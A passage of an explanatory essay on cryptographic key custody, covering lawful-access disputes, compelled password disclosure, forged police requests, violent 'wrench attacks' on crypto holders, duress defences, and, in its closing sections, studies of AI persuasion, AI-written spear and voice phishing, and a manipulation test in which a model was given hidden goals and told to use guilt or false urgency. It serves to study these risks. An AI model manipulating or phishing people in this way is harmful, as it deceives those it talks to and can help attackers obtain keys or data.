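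That key protected every user's connection, so the FBI could have used it to decrypt the traffic entering and leaving Lavabit's server, including passwords, though the government said its equipment would keep only the data it was entitled to. Levison offered to collect the one user's data himself for $3,500. The government refused, partly because it wanted the data immediately and did not want to depend on him.

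On 2 August Levison handed over the key material as an 11-page printout in tiny type, which the FBI could not practically use. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied an electronic copy. He did so two days after the fines began and closed the company the next day. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding because Levison had not raised his main objections in the lower court. The appeals court did not decide whether the government may demand a key that protects all of a company's customers when it wants to monitor only one of them.

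When the court documents became public in October 2013, the CA GoDaddy revoked Lavabit's certificate. Under a CA's rules, a private key is compromised once someone else has obtained it, even by court order.

### BitLocker keys and the FBI

Microsoft's BitLocker recovery keys allow a much narrower search. In January 2026 Forbes reported that the company had given the FBI the keys to three laptops in Guam, where investigators were examining alleged fraud against a Covid-19 unemployment scheme. TechRepublic, summarising the Forbes story, calls it the first publicly known case in which Microsoft handed over BitLocker keys.

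Microsoft says it receives about 20 requests a year for BitLocker keys and cannot meet many of them because the customers never uploaded their keys. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys*, writes that Microsoft provides access about 20 times a year, but that figure appears to include requests the company could not meet.

This case is good evidence for supporters of lawful access. A warrant covered particular computers, the company released only the keys to those computers, and nobody has reported a theft from the store of recovery keys. A thief who stole the keys would still need the laptops or copies of their disks to read any data. However, the investigation concerned benefit fraud, whereas governments usually justify access by citing terrorism and child abuse.

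Critics object to Microsoft storing recovery keys by default. Many Windows 11 users upload their key during setup without deliberately choosing to, so Microsoft holds a very large number of keys to comply with a few warrants and help a larger number of customers who get locked out. Matt Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Forbes that Microsoft could encrypt the keys before they reach its servers, as Apple and Google do for some data. Microsoft replies that customers can best decide how to manage their keys. They can keep a recovery key on a USB stick or on paper, but they will lose their data if they lose both the key and the password.

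### Britain's notice to Apple

Apple customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys to most of their iCloud data, including device backups, on their own devices. For other customers, Apple holds the keys to the backups and can open them for a court. Those backups can include the key to the customer's end-to-end encrypted messages.

In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Reading a customer's data still requires a separate warrant. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users that February. Martin writes that Apple seems in effect to have complied with the notice by withdrawing the feature, though the notice's terms are secret. Euronews' *Apple challenges the UK's second attempt to gain access to iCloud data*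 (2026) describes the withdrawal as a way for Apple to avoid building a back door.

The first notice reportedly covered customers in other countries too, and American politicians objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* reports that the second notice applies only to users in the UK.

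Apple had challenged the first notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal dismissed that claim after circumstances changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty have brought their own claim with two individuals.

Most of the argument so far has been about secrecy. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), the government at first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret. It then refused to confirm or deny that it had issued a notice. US lawmakers told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US vice-president and attorney general but forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

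On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, and rejected the claim that confirming it would damage national security. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows". *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also found that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice.

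The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and its contents are still secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc reports that the judges can decide two of Apple's five objections entirely in public. One concerns whether the power covers interception outside Britain, and the other whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

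*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) notes that on 21 November people outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection. All customers in Britain have lost that option, whether or not police suspect them of anything. An intruder or a corrupt employee at Apple could therefore steal more data from customers in Britain than from those in countries where customers can keep the keys themselves.

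### Ordering a company to change its software

A provider that does not have a key cannot hand it over or lose it to a thief. But the customer's device still runs the provider's software, and that software handles the key or the decrypted data.

In February 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple did not have the passcode. The order required Apple to write a version of its operating system without the protections against passcode guessing, such as a feature that could erase the phone after ten wrong attempts. Apple refused and argued that governments everywhere would demand the same tool. The FBI dropped the case in March after paying someone else to get into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order.

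Police have also changed software without the provider's help. In 2020 French investigators took over servers of EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and used them to install a program that copied messages from users' phones. Europol counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests by mid-2023. The operation gave police evidence without an escrow system, but they had to infect thousands of phones, and some of the users may have committed no crime.

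Targeted updates are harder to hide if the publisher records every release in a public log and devices refuse any version that is missing from it. A special version for one suspect would then either fail to install or appear in the log, where outsiders could find it. If the source code is public, independent experts can also check that the released version matches it. These defences only expose secret changes, so they don't stop a government from openly requiring a company to remove a feature, as Britain appears to have done.

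### Punishing people who refuse to disclose a password

If no provider has the key, the authorities can turn to the person who does. The penalties vary widely.

| Country | Maximum penalty for refusing | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2 years in prison, or 5 in cases of national security or child indecency | A formal notice, usually with a judge's permission |
| France | 3 years and €270,000, or 5 years and €450,000 if disclosure could have prevented or limited a crime | The encryption may have served to prepare or commit a crime |
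| Australia | 5 years, or 10 for serious offences | A magistrate's order |
| United States | No general disclosure offence, but a judge can jail someone for contempt | The constitutional right not to incriminate oneself |

In 2010 a British court sentenced 19-year-old Oliver Drage to 16 weeks in custody for refusing to give police a 50-character password. British courts have held that a key, much like a document, exists independently of a suspect's will, so demanding it does not necessarily breach the right to silence. If a suspect presents enough evidence to raise a real question about whether they still have the password, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they do.

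American courts disagree about whether disclosing a password is testimony. Some allow an order to disclose it if the government already knows that the suspect can unlock the device, because the disclosure would then reveal nothing new about the suspect. New Jersey's supreme court accepted this reasoning in 2020, but Pennsylvania's and Indiana's refused to compel suspects in similar cases. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police officer, spent more than four years in jail for refusing to decrypt two hard drives, although prosecutors had not charged him. An appeals court freed him in 2020 after ruling that the law limited such confinement to 18 months.

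Laws that compel people to hand over keys work least well on those with the most to hide. Someone who expects 20 years in prison for what is on a disk has good reason to accept two or five for staying silent. An honest custodian has no such reason and would probably comply. If using a key requires a quorum of custodians, placing them in different countries can limit what one court obtains, provided too few live in that court's country to form a quorum. The court could still order a company under its jurisdiction to ask the other custodians to take part.

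### European proposals

The European Commission's internal security strategy of April 2025, ProtectEU, calls for ways to give police lawful access to encrypted data, according to PC Format's *Unia Europejska* (2025). In June 2025 the Commission followed it with a plan to identify suitable technologies and to improve Europol's ability to decrypt data from 2030. Neither document obliges companies to hold keys or describes the kind of concrete design that Abelson and colleagues asked for.

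A separate dispute concerns scanning messages for images of child sexual abuse. An app can compare a picture with known illegal images before encrypting it, so scanning needs no escrowed key. But it puts a program that inspects private messages on every user's phone. The European Commission proposed in 2022 that authorities should be able to order such scanning. Member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their version of the proposal in November 2025.

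Temporary rules allow companies to scan messages voluntarily. In July 2026 the European Parliament backed another extension but voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026). Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports that Parliament dropped an earlier demand for court approval. On 23 July the member states approved a renewal that lets companies resume scanning, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026). The rules now run until 2028. Because scanning is voluntary, they do not force any provider to open an encrypted chat.

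### What a false request could obtain

A lawful access channel gives someone who wants a customer's data new people to deceive. They no longer have to deceive the customer or break into a device, because they can pose as a police officer to the provider, mislead a judge with false evidence, or take over a real officer's account.

Criminals already forge government requests to obtain data less sensitive than keys. US companies may disclose information without a court order in an emergency, such as a threat to someone's life. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent forged emergency requests. In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were sending such requests from hacked government email accounts. Like a help-desk agent, the employee who receives a request must judge whether the sender is genuine,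 with the added fear that someone may die if they hesitate.

The number of possible senders makes the problem worse, as the number of users did at M&S. The United States has about 18,000 law-enforcement agencies. An attacker who could try them all, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of success at each, would have about an 83% chance of taking over at least one usable account. The access system would determine what that account could unlock. A forged request today may yield an address, but a successful request to an escrow agent could yield years of messages.

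An intruder who bypasses the requests and reaches the access system could gain far more. The Greek intruders chose whom to tap, and Salt Typhoon copied data about people US investigators had targeted. A thief with a master escrow key could decrypt any recorded message the system covered.

Secrecy also makes a forged order harder to detect. Investigators usually forbid a provider to tell the customer about a warrant, for the good reason that a suspect might destroy evidence. A customer whose data went to an impostor would therefore not hear about it either. By contrast, an employee whose password an impostor has reset may get an email and object. Splitting the key between two agencies, as Clipper did, gives little protection if both trust the same forged order.

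Providers can guard against forged orders by calling the agency on a number they already have and confirming each order with the court named on it. They can also limit how many accounts one officer may request, and notify customers once a fixed period of secrecy ends. Courts could sign their orders digitally, which would make the orders hard to forge from a hacked police email account. But a court's signing key would need its own custodians, and an impostor who persuaded a judge with false evidence would still get a genuine signature.

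## Violence and threats against key holders

A court that orders someone to hand over a key has to follow rules, and the law limits the penalty for refusing, whereas a robber can threaten to kill the key holder or the holder's children. Using violence or threats to get a key is called a "wrench attack", after an XKCD comic in which two people plan to skip the codebreaking and hit a man with a $5 wrench until he gives up his password.

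Most public evidence of attacks on key holders comes from cryptocurrency, where such attacks are unusually lucrative. One person often holds the whole key, and Olejnik's *Physical attacks on crypto holders* points out that no bank stands between that key and the money. Anyone who gets the key, or the recovery phrase from which software can rebuild it, can move all the money within minutes, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer. Threats against other key holders are harder to count. An official who gives up a government key under threat loses no money, and the government has good reason to keep quiet about it.

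### The first systematic study

*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews, news reports and forum posts. It counts an incident only if someone physically targeted an owner and used force or threats to take cryptocurrency or the means to access it.

News reports from December 2014 to October 2023 described 105 attacks. The largest groups were 38 burglaries, 24 kidnappings and 23 robberies, and six cases were mainly murders. Attackers relied on physical violence in 49 cases and on firearms in 25. About a quarter of the attacks happened when people met to trade cryptocurrency in person. In 27 cases the victim was a professional or public figure in the cryptocurrency business, and in five the attackers were corrupt police officers. The attackers got what they wanted in 70 cases and failed in 29, typically because the wallet was empty or the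 victim gave false access details or refused to give in.

The ten interviews covered 11 attacks. All the victims had volunteered as experts and revealed only during the interview that they had been attacked. One victim was paying with bitcoin in a pub when a man saw the balance on the phone's screen, stabbed the victim and ran off with the phone. The researchers also searched about 110 million posts on 36 underground forums and found no reports of attacks. They found three victims' accounts of attacks in 45 million posts on Bitcointalk, a forum for cryptocurrency users.

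Victims had reported only two of the 11 interview cases to the police. Some feared that a report would expose them as cryptocurrency owners and attract more attackers, and others doubted that the police would take them seriously. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* adds that some victims hold untaxed or illegal money and cannot report an attack without incriminating themselves. Eleven cases are too few to estimate how many attacks go unreported, but they suggest that the news underreports attacks involving people the victim knows. Friends, relatives or business partners took part in five of the 11, compared with about a tenth of the attacks covered in the press.

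### Two counts for 2026

Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, and CertiK, which sells security assessments, published figures on violent crypto attacks for the first half of 2026. Both companies benefit if customers worry about these attacks. Their headline totals, $30 million and $124.1 million, measure different things. The table combines Chainalysis's count with figures from The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) and CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026).

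| First half of 2026 | Chainalysis | CertiK |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents worldwide | 46, to late June | 52 |
| Incidents in France | 30 | 33 |
| Money that victims gave up | More than $30 million, in 12 incidents | No separate figure |
| Total including failed demands and recovered funds | $107 million | $124.1 million |
| Kidnappings | About 24 | 16 |
| Home invasions | About 17 | 20 |

The comparable totals are therefore $107 million and $124.1 million. The gap in the last two rows comes mostly from how incidents are classified. If Chainalysis counted every forced entry as a home invasion, about six of its kidnappings would move to that category, leaving 18 kidnappings and 23 home invasions.

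A single case can also account for most of the money taken. According to CertiK, attackers forced a British victim to surrender about $24 million in March. If Chainalysis included that case, the other 11 payments made up only a small part of its total.

Attackers are succeeding less often. According to Chainalysis, victims paid in 67% of attempts in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% in early 2026. The 2024 figure is close to the 71% success rate in the older news reports once cases with no known outcome are excluded. Chainalysis attributes the fall to a wave of less selective attacks in France, but heavier press coverage of failed attempts could also account for part of it.

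CertiK reports that exposure rose almost twelvefold from the first half of 2025, when it recorded only $10.5 million. That comparison is weak because Chainalysis's broader total for all of 2025 was $180 million, down from $316 million in 2024, and a few large ransom demands could account for most of the difference. CertiK's incident count rose less sharply, from 39 to 52, and all of that increase came in the first quarter.

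Both companies miss most of the incidents that police know about. CertiK counts only cases it could verify from public sources. It cites the French interior minister's figure of 77 incidents in France in the first half of the year, more than twice its own count.

### Leaked tax records and attacks on relatives

A robber first has to find someone with cryptocurrency. French authorities allege that in 2024 a tax official in the Paris area stole and sold files listing the names, addresses, phone numbers and holdings of wealthy cryptocurrency owners. The official had no access to anyone's keys but could tell an attacker where to find the people who did. In January 2026 Waltio, a company that prepares cryptocurrency tax reports, disclosed a separate breach affecting about 50,000 users.

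Chainalysis considers the tax files the most likely cause of the French wave of attacks, according to The Block. There is some reason to doubt this. Attackers who knew how much each victim owned should have succeeded more often, but Chainalysis's own figures show that the success rate fell, and it calls the recent attacks indiscriminate. Perhaps the original buyers of the files chose their targets carefully and later gangs copied them with poorer information. CertiK says it cannot tell from its data how often attackers used information from insiders. It also points to France's large cryptocurrency industry and other big leaks of personal data as possible factors.

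Such records are hard to avoid. Exchanges must verify their customers' identities, and since January 2026 EU rules have also required cryptocurrency companies to report customers' transactions to tax authorities. These rules help governments catch tax evaders and money launderers, but they also create what one of Ordekian's interviewees called "a shopping list for criminals" by recording which people are rich and hold money that is easy to move.

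A key holder who resists threats to themselves may still give in to protect a child. Chainalysis found that attackers targeted relatives or acquaintances in 25% to 30% of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021. In France, the share was more than 40%. Loupia's *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto et sept suspects arrêtés* (2026) reports that on 8 January five men held a couple and their three children at home near Le Mans for 40 minutes to get an access code. Police detained seven suspects in November. The sums are not always large. RTL's *Pas-de-Calais : une famille séquestrée à son domicile* (2026) describes four masked men who held a family in northern France and made the father transfer €40,000.

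French prosecutors reported about 200 arrests by mid-year, but the people who enter victims' homes are often not the organisers. Police suspect three men of directing attacks over social media from their prison cells (Loupia, 2026, *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies*).

### Withdrawal delays

Jameson Lopp, who keeps the public list of attacks from which Ordekian and colleagues took most of their news reports, argues on Casa's blog that the only protection against coercion is to have no immediate access to the money. He co-founded Casa, which sells custody products built on that idea. Two of the news cases provide some support for it. In both, attackers forced victims to start a transfer from an exchange that held withdrawals for 24 hours, and the victims reported the transfers in time to stop them.

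A delay works only if the holder cannot remove it, since attackers would otherwise order the holder to remove it. Someone must also be free to cancel the transfer, either the victim after the attackers leave or another person who notices a problem. Attackers can respond by holding the victim until the money moves. In April 2026, kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days, which is much longer than the delays at most exchanges.

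A one-day delay would therefore turn a 40-minute robbery into a day-long kidnapping. That would be worse for a victim whose attackers went ahead, but fewer attackers might try. Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* quotes Chainalysis's explanation that kidnapping takes much more planning and leaves the attackers exposed for longer. Attackers also have to know about the delay in advance. Robbers who learn of it only after tying up a family may not believe it, or may take out their frustration on the victims.

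This protection also slows owners' access to their own money. CertiK recommends keeping a small wallet for daily spending and putting the rest behind delays and spending limits. A victim can also hand over the small wallet during an attack.

### Shares held in other places

An owner can use a 2-of-3 rule, which requires any two of three keys, and keep one key at home, one in a bank's deposit box and one with a lawyer. A robber who arrives at night then finds only one key, which is useless alone. Attackers can use the public blockchain to choose a target, but if the victim has a multi-signature wallet, they can also check there that he needs another signature, which can help him prove that he can't pay.

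Attackers can still force the client to phone the lawyer. The lawyer would hear the client's real voice, and the client could correctly answer a question like the one that exposed the impersonator of Ferrari's chief executive. The lawyer therefore needs a rule that no phone call can override, such as meeting the client alone before signing. The client's family should also know the rule, because attackers may question them separately.

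A quorum cannot protect against a ransom that the other custodians decide to pay. In January 2025 kidnappers seized David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger. They cut off one of his fingers and sent it to his associates with their demand, as Lopp's interviewer recounts in Unchained's *Physical Attacks Are on the Rise*. In such a case, the other custodians could use their shares to save a colleague, without being deceived or corrupt. The quorum formula doesn't account for this cooperation because it treats each custodian as someone the attacker must defeat.

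The kidnappers in the Malaysian case demanded 10 million USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and the victim's family paid 3 million. The authorities froze and recovered 2.46 million of it. The company that issues USDT can freeze it at any address. Bitcoin has no issuer with that power, which may be one reason 26 of the attackers in the news reports demanded bitcoin specifically.

### Duress codes and decoy wallets

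A duress code looks like an ordinary PIN or password, but when the victim enters it, it can send a silent alarm, erase the key or open an account with little money in it.

An alarm helps only if someone can arrive in time without making the attackers panic. Banks have considered emergency PINs for cash machines for decades, but US Federal Trade Commission staff reported in 2010 that no bank had ever introduced one. Police have more time to respond to a 40-minute home invasion than to a robbery at a cash machine, but they arrive at a house where people are being held hostage. Erasing the key protects the money if the owner has a backup elsewhere, but it leaves the victim with attackers who have gained nothing and know the key was erased.

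An owner who is threatened can give the attacker access to a decoy wallet. Many hardware wallets combine the recovery phrase with an extra passphrase that the owner chooses. Every passphrase, even a mistyped one, opens a valid wallet, so the device never shows that a passphrase is wrong. The owner can keep a small sum behind one passphrase and the savings behind another, and reveal only the first.

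Ordekian and colleagues list false access details among the common reasons attacks fail, so attackers do sometimes accept a lie or run out of time to disprove it. The paper does not say how often this happened or what the attackers did to victims who lied. A decoy wallet is least convincing to someone who has bought the victim's tax file, because robbers who expect €900,000 will not leave with €5,000. If the victim has used the hidden wallet, the robbers may also be able to trace its transactions on the blockchain.

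### Deniable encryption

Deniable encryption applies the same idea to files. The simplest version uses XOR and a random key as long as the message. Encrypting the message 1010 with the key 0110 gives 1100. If someone demands the key, the owner can hand over 1111 instead, which turns 1100 into the harmless message 0011. The encrypted text doesn't reveal which key is genuine, because for any message of the same length, some key decrypts the text to that message.

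A key as long as the data is impractical for a whole disk, so programs such as VeraCrypt use hidden volumes. The program fills the free space of an encrypted volume with random-looking data. The owner can put a second encrypted volume in that space, where it looks like the surrounding data. One password opens the outer volume, which holds a few plausible private files, and another opens the hidden one.

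Traces elsewhere on the computer can reveal a hidden volume. *Defeating Encrypted and Deniable File Systems* (2008), by Czeskis, St. Hilaire and colleagues, examined an early version of the hidden-volume feature in TrueCrypt, VeraCrypt's predecessor, and found that Windows and programs such as Microsoft Word left traces of the hidden files in ordinary storage. An attacker who copies the disk at two different times may also notice changes in supposedly empty space.

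Even with perfect deniability, a victim who has surrendered everything cannot prove it. Suppose an attacker believes there is a 30% chance that another volume or wallet exists. Opening the outer volume doesn't lower that figure much, since a person with a hidden volume would do the same. If the attacker has time and expects the hidden data to be valuable enough, he has reason to continue the violence. A victim who has a hidden volume could stop it by revealing that volume, but someone who never made one has no such option. The feature therefore endangers everyone known to use the software, including people who never turned it on.

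This argument is strongest when the captor has plenty of time, as a secret police force does. Robbers who fear that a neighbour will call the police may take the decoy and leave. No published data compares injuries among victims who did and did not use deniable systems, so nobody can say which effect is larger. A withdrawal delay or a key in a bank vault avoids the problem, because attackers can check for themselves that the victim is unable to pay, even under violence. They can still use violence to force others to pay a ransom.

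### A password the user cannot describe

Another idea is to give people a secret they can use but can't reveal. *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues, 2012) tested this using implicit learning, in which people acquire a skill without being able to explain it.

Participants played a computer game in which circles fell down six columns, and pressed the matching key as each circle reached the bottom. Most of the circles followed a repeating sequence of 30 key presses that the players were not told about. In each sequence, every key followed every other key exactly once. About 248 billion sequences fit that rule, which is equivalent to a random key of about 38 bits. Training took about 45 minutes. To log in later, a user played a game that mixed the trained sequence with unfamiliar ones, and the computer checked whether the user did better on the trained one.

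On average, players recruited online performed better on their own sequence straight after training, and still did one or two weeks later. They could not reconstruct the sequence and were poor at recognising parts of it. A robber who beat such a person might therefore still not learn the password.

But the robber can force the person to play the game. The design depends on a login that an attacker cannot supervise, such as one at the guarded entrance to a building. It would not protect someone with a wallet at home. The computer also has to store the sequence to test for it, so a thief could steal it from there. A player's slight advantage on some key presses can justify opening a door, but it does not provide the exact digits needed to decrypt a file or sign a payment.

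### What carries over to institutions

Custodians at a CA or a bank usually work in the conditions this design assumes. Guards control the building, the key stays in an HSM, and several people must act together. A gang that seized one of IANA's crypto officers at home would get only the key to a deposit box in a guarded building and would still have to control several other people at the ceremony.

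Guards at a workplace offer less protection when the threat is somewhere else. In December 2004 armed men took over the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast and held their families hostage. The officials followed instructions to go to work as normal, and that evening they helped the gang remove £26.5 million in cash. Requiring two people to approve the removal would not have helped, because the gang controlled both officials. Institutions that hold valuable keys therefore need a way for a custodian to signal duress without the hostage-takers finding out, and colleagues with the authority to stop the procedure when they receive that signal. Delaying the procedure also helps, because it gives someone more time to notice that a family is missing.

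Coercion also suits theft better than long-term spying. A cryptocurrency thief needs only a few minutes of control and doesn't mind if the victim calls the police afterwards. A spy who wants to read messages for years must keep the key's owner from finding out, because the owner can replace the key once a freed custodian reports the threat. The spy would have to keep the custodian too afraid to report it. The nine unreported attacks in the interviews suggest that this is possible, but it gets harder with every additional custodian.

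There is very little evidence on how often anyone tries to use violence against companies that hold keys. Ordekian and colleagues found three cases in which robbers broke into cryptocurrency companies and assaulted employees. Yavas and Brömme (2026), in *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3*, chose the three most damaging thefts they could find, from Bybit, Ronin and DMM Bitcoin, and none involved reported violence. Bybit alone lost almost 50 times the $30 million that Chainalysis attributes to violence in the first half of 2026. The lack of reported violence in these thefts may mean that guards and quorums deter violent gangs, or only that the North Korean hackers linked to all three could work more safely from a distance.

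Research on recovering lost keys has a similar gap. Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026) reviewed 77 studies of recovery methods for cryptocurrency and related systems, of which 57 covered wallets that people manage themselves and only 11 covered institutional custody. They found weaker evidence on how recovery works under stress than on whether the protocols are feasible. An emergency procedure that quickly restores access after an accident could also restore it for a custodian who is being coerced because someone is held hostage at their home, and few published tests show whether the staff running the procedure would notice the coercion.

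## What superhuman persuasion or organisational reach would add

The attackers in the cases so far were people who could each hold only one conversation at a time. An AI system might persuade better than any human, or approach thousands of people at once. It might also help an attacker buy or join an organisation that holds keys, and the attacker would then no longer need to deceive anyone outside it.

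### How to measure persuasion

A persuader is superhuman at a particular request if it gets more people to agree than the best human persuaders would with the same information, time and means of contact. Skill at one kind of request may not carry over to another. For key custody, the relevant number is p, the chance in the quorum formula that a custodian yields. Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring p with real custodians.

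Researchers usually measure something easier, such as how far a conversation moves someone's stated opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. By that measure, AI is already superhuman at persuasion in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data.

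In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows how many points each human group moved opinion, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

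| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

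The lead over the coached debaters comes from one experiment, while the other leads come from a pooled analysis of three. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

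The AI normally answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more claims moved opinion further, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

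In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company asked people to give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

These effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

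### Why a custodian is a harder target

Giving away a key is a much bigger step than changing one's mind about a policy. The participants had agreed to a paid conversation, and the most they could lose was the pound they had just received. A CA administrator who is asked to sign a false certificate can consult a colleague first, and could lose their career or go to prison for knowingly signing it. The value of p therefore can't be estimated from an average shift of 13 points on an opinion scale. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that AI's persuasiveness may differ when more is at stake.

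The AI's lead also came from how much it wrote. That would help less on the phone, where help-desk attackers often work, because an AI caller can't speak much faster than a human and still be understood. It could know more about the employee it was impersonating and answer questions without hesitating, but the experiments didn't measure that advantage. It could write at length in email, but a long message would look odd from a colleague who normally writes one line.

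### Phishing emails written by AI

Experiments on phishing are more relevant because they measure what people do. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that divided 101 participants into four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked on a link, compared with 54% of those sent personalised emails by human experts, 54% of those sent emails that AI produced without help, and 56% of those sent emails that AI produced with human help. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between AI and the experts.

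In a much larger trial, a human still wrote more effective personalised phishing emails than an AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For 3,310 of them, a program searched the web using the employee's email address. Language models then summarised the results, chose a fictitious sender and wrote a personal message. Ten per cent of these employees clicked the link. A security researcher who spent seven minutes on each email got clicks from 24 of 99 recipients (24%). Generic phishing emails got about 4%, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

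The automated emails cost about three cents each, or about 30 cents per click, while the human writer needed almost half an hour per click. An attacker would still choose the human to target one particular administrator, but would choose the program if anyone at the university would do.

Most of the generic emails in the trial went to employees with no public information online. Among employees who had some, the rate for generic emails was between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the subgroup, so personalisation may have added less than the headline figures suggest. On the other hand, the university had warned its staff to expect fake phishing, which probably lowered the results, and better models would probably have outperformed the small ones that the researchers ran on a single graphics processor.

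A click is also only the start of an attack, and a passkey can still stop the login theft meant to follow.

### Phone calls and requests for secrets

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) had each of 4,100 American adults hear a recording or read a transcript of a scam call and say whether they would do what the caller asked. Across five scams, 16.5% answered yes or were unsure. The highest figure was 36.1%, for a call that used a cloned voice to impersonate a sister in distress.

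Calls claiming to come from MasterCard or Gmail support worked least well, and these most resemble a call from a fake IT department. The participants were judging an imaginary situation, and the researchers counted unsure answers as willingness to comply, so the figures don't show how many people would give anything away in a real call.

In their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers also estimate that a scammer who paid human callers US wages would lose $27 an hour, while one who used the better AI voices would earn $1 to $3 an hour, not counting the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger today is cheap automation, though they do not rule out superhuman techniques in future.

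Chatbots can also collect the personal details that help-desk impostors need. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested this with 502 people and found that chatbots designed to draw out such details obtained more of them than ordinary chatbots did. But the participants were talking about themselves and had no employer's secret to protect.

A custodian who would refuse a stranger might help a friend. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for a week without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten volunteers (46%) and the human partners about four (18%). The volunteers also trusted the AI more.

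The sample was very small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff with six hours of training. The researchers also told the volunteers to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real custodian could stop replying.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. Some gangs already used language models to draft and translate messages, but the interviewees stressed that gangs left the final stage, in which the victim pays, to their most experienced people. That stage most resembles getting a custodian to hand over a key, and professional criminals did not trust AI with it at the time.

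### Developers' tests for manipulation

Some AI companies test their models for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added it to the risks its safety framework tracks, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation of it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read information cards that favoured one side, and others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal. In about half of the conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt or false urgency.

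On policy and investments, the model changed more people's beliefs than the cards did. It also got more people to agree to sign a petition or stake part of a bonus on an investment. The results on supplements were mixed, and on one measure the cards did better than the model did when it had no instructions to manipulate.

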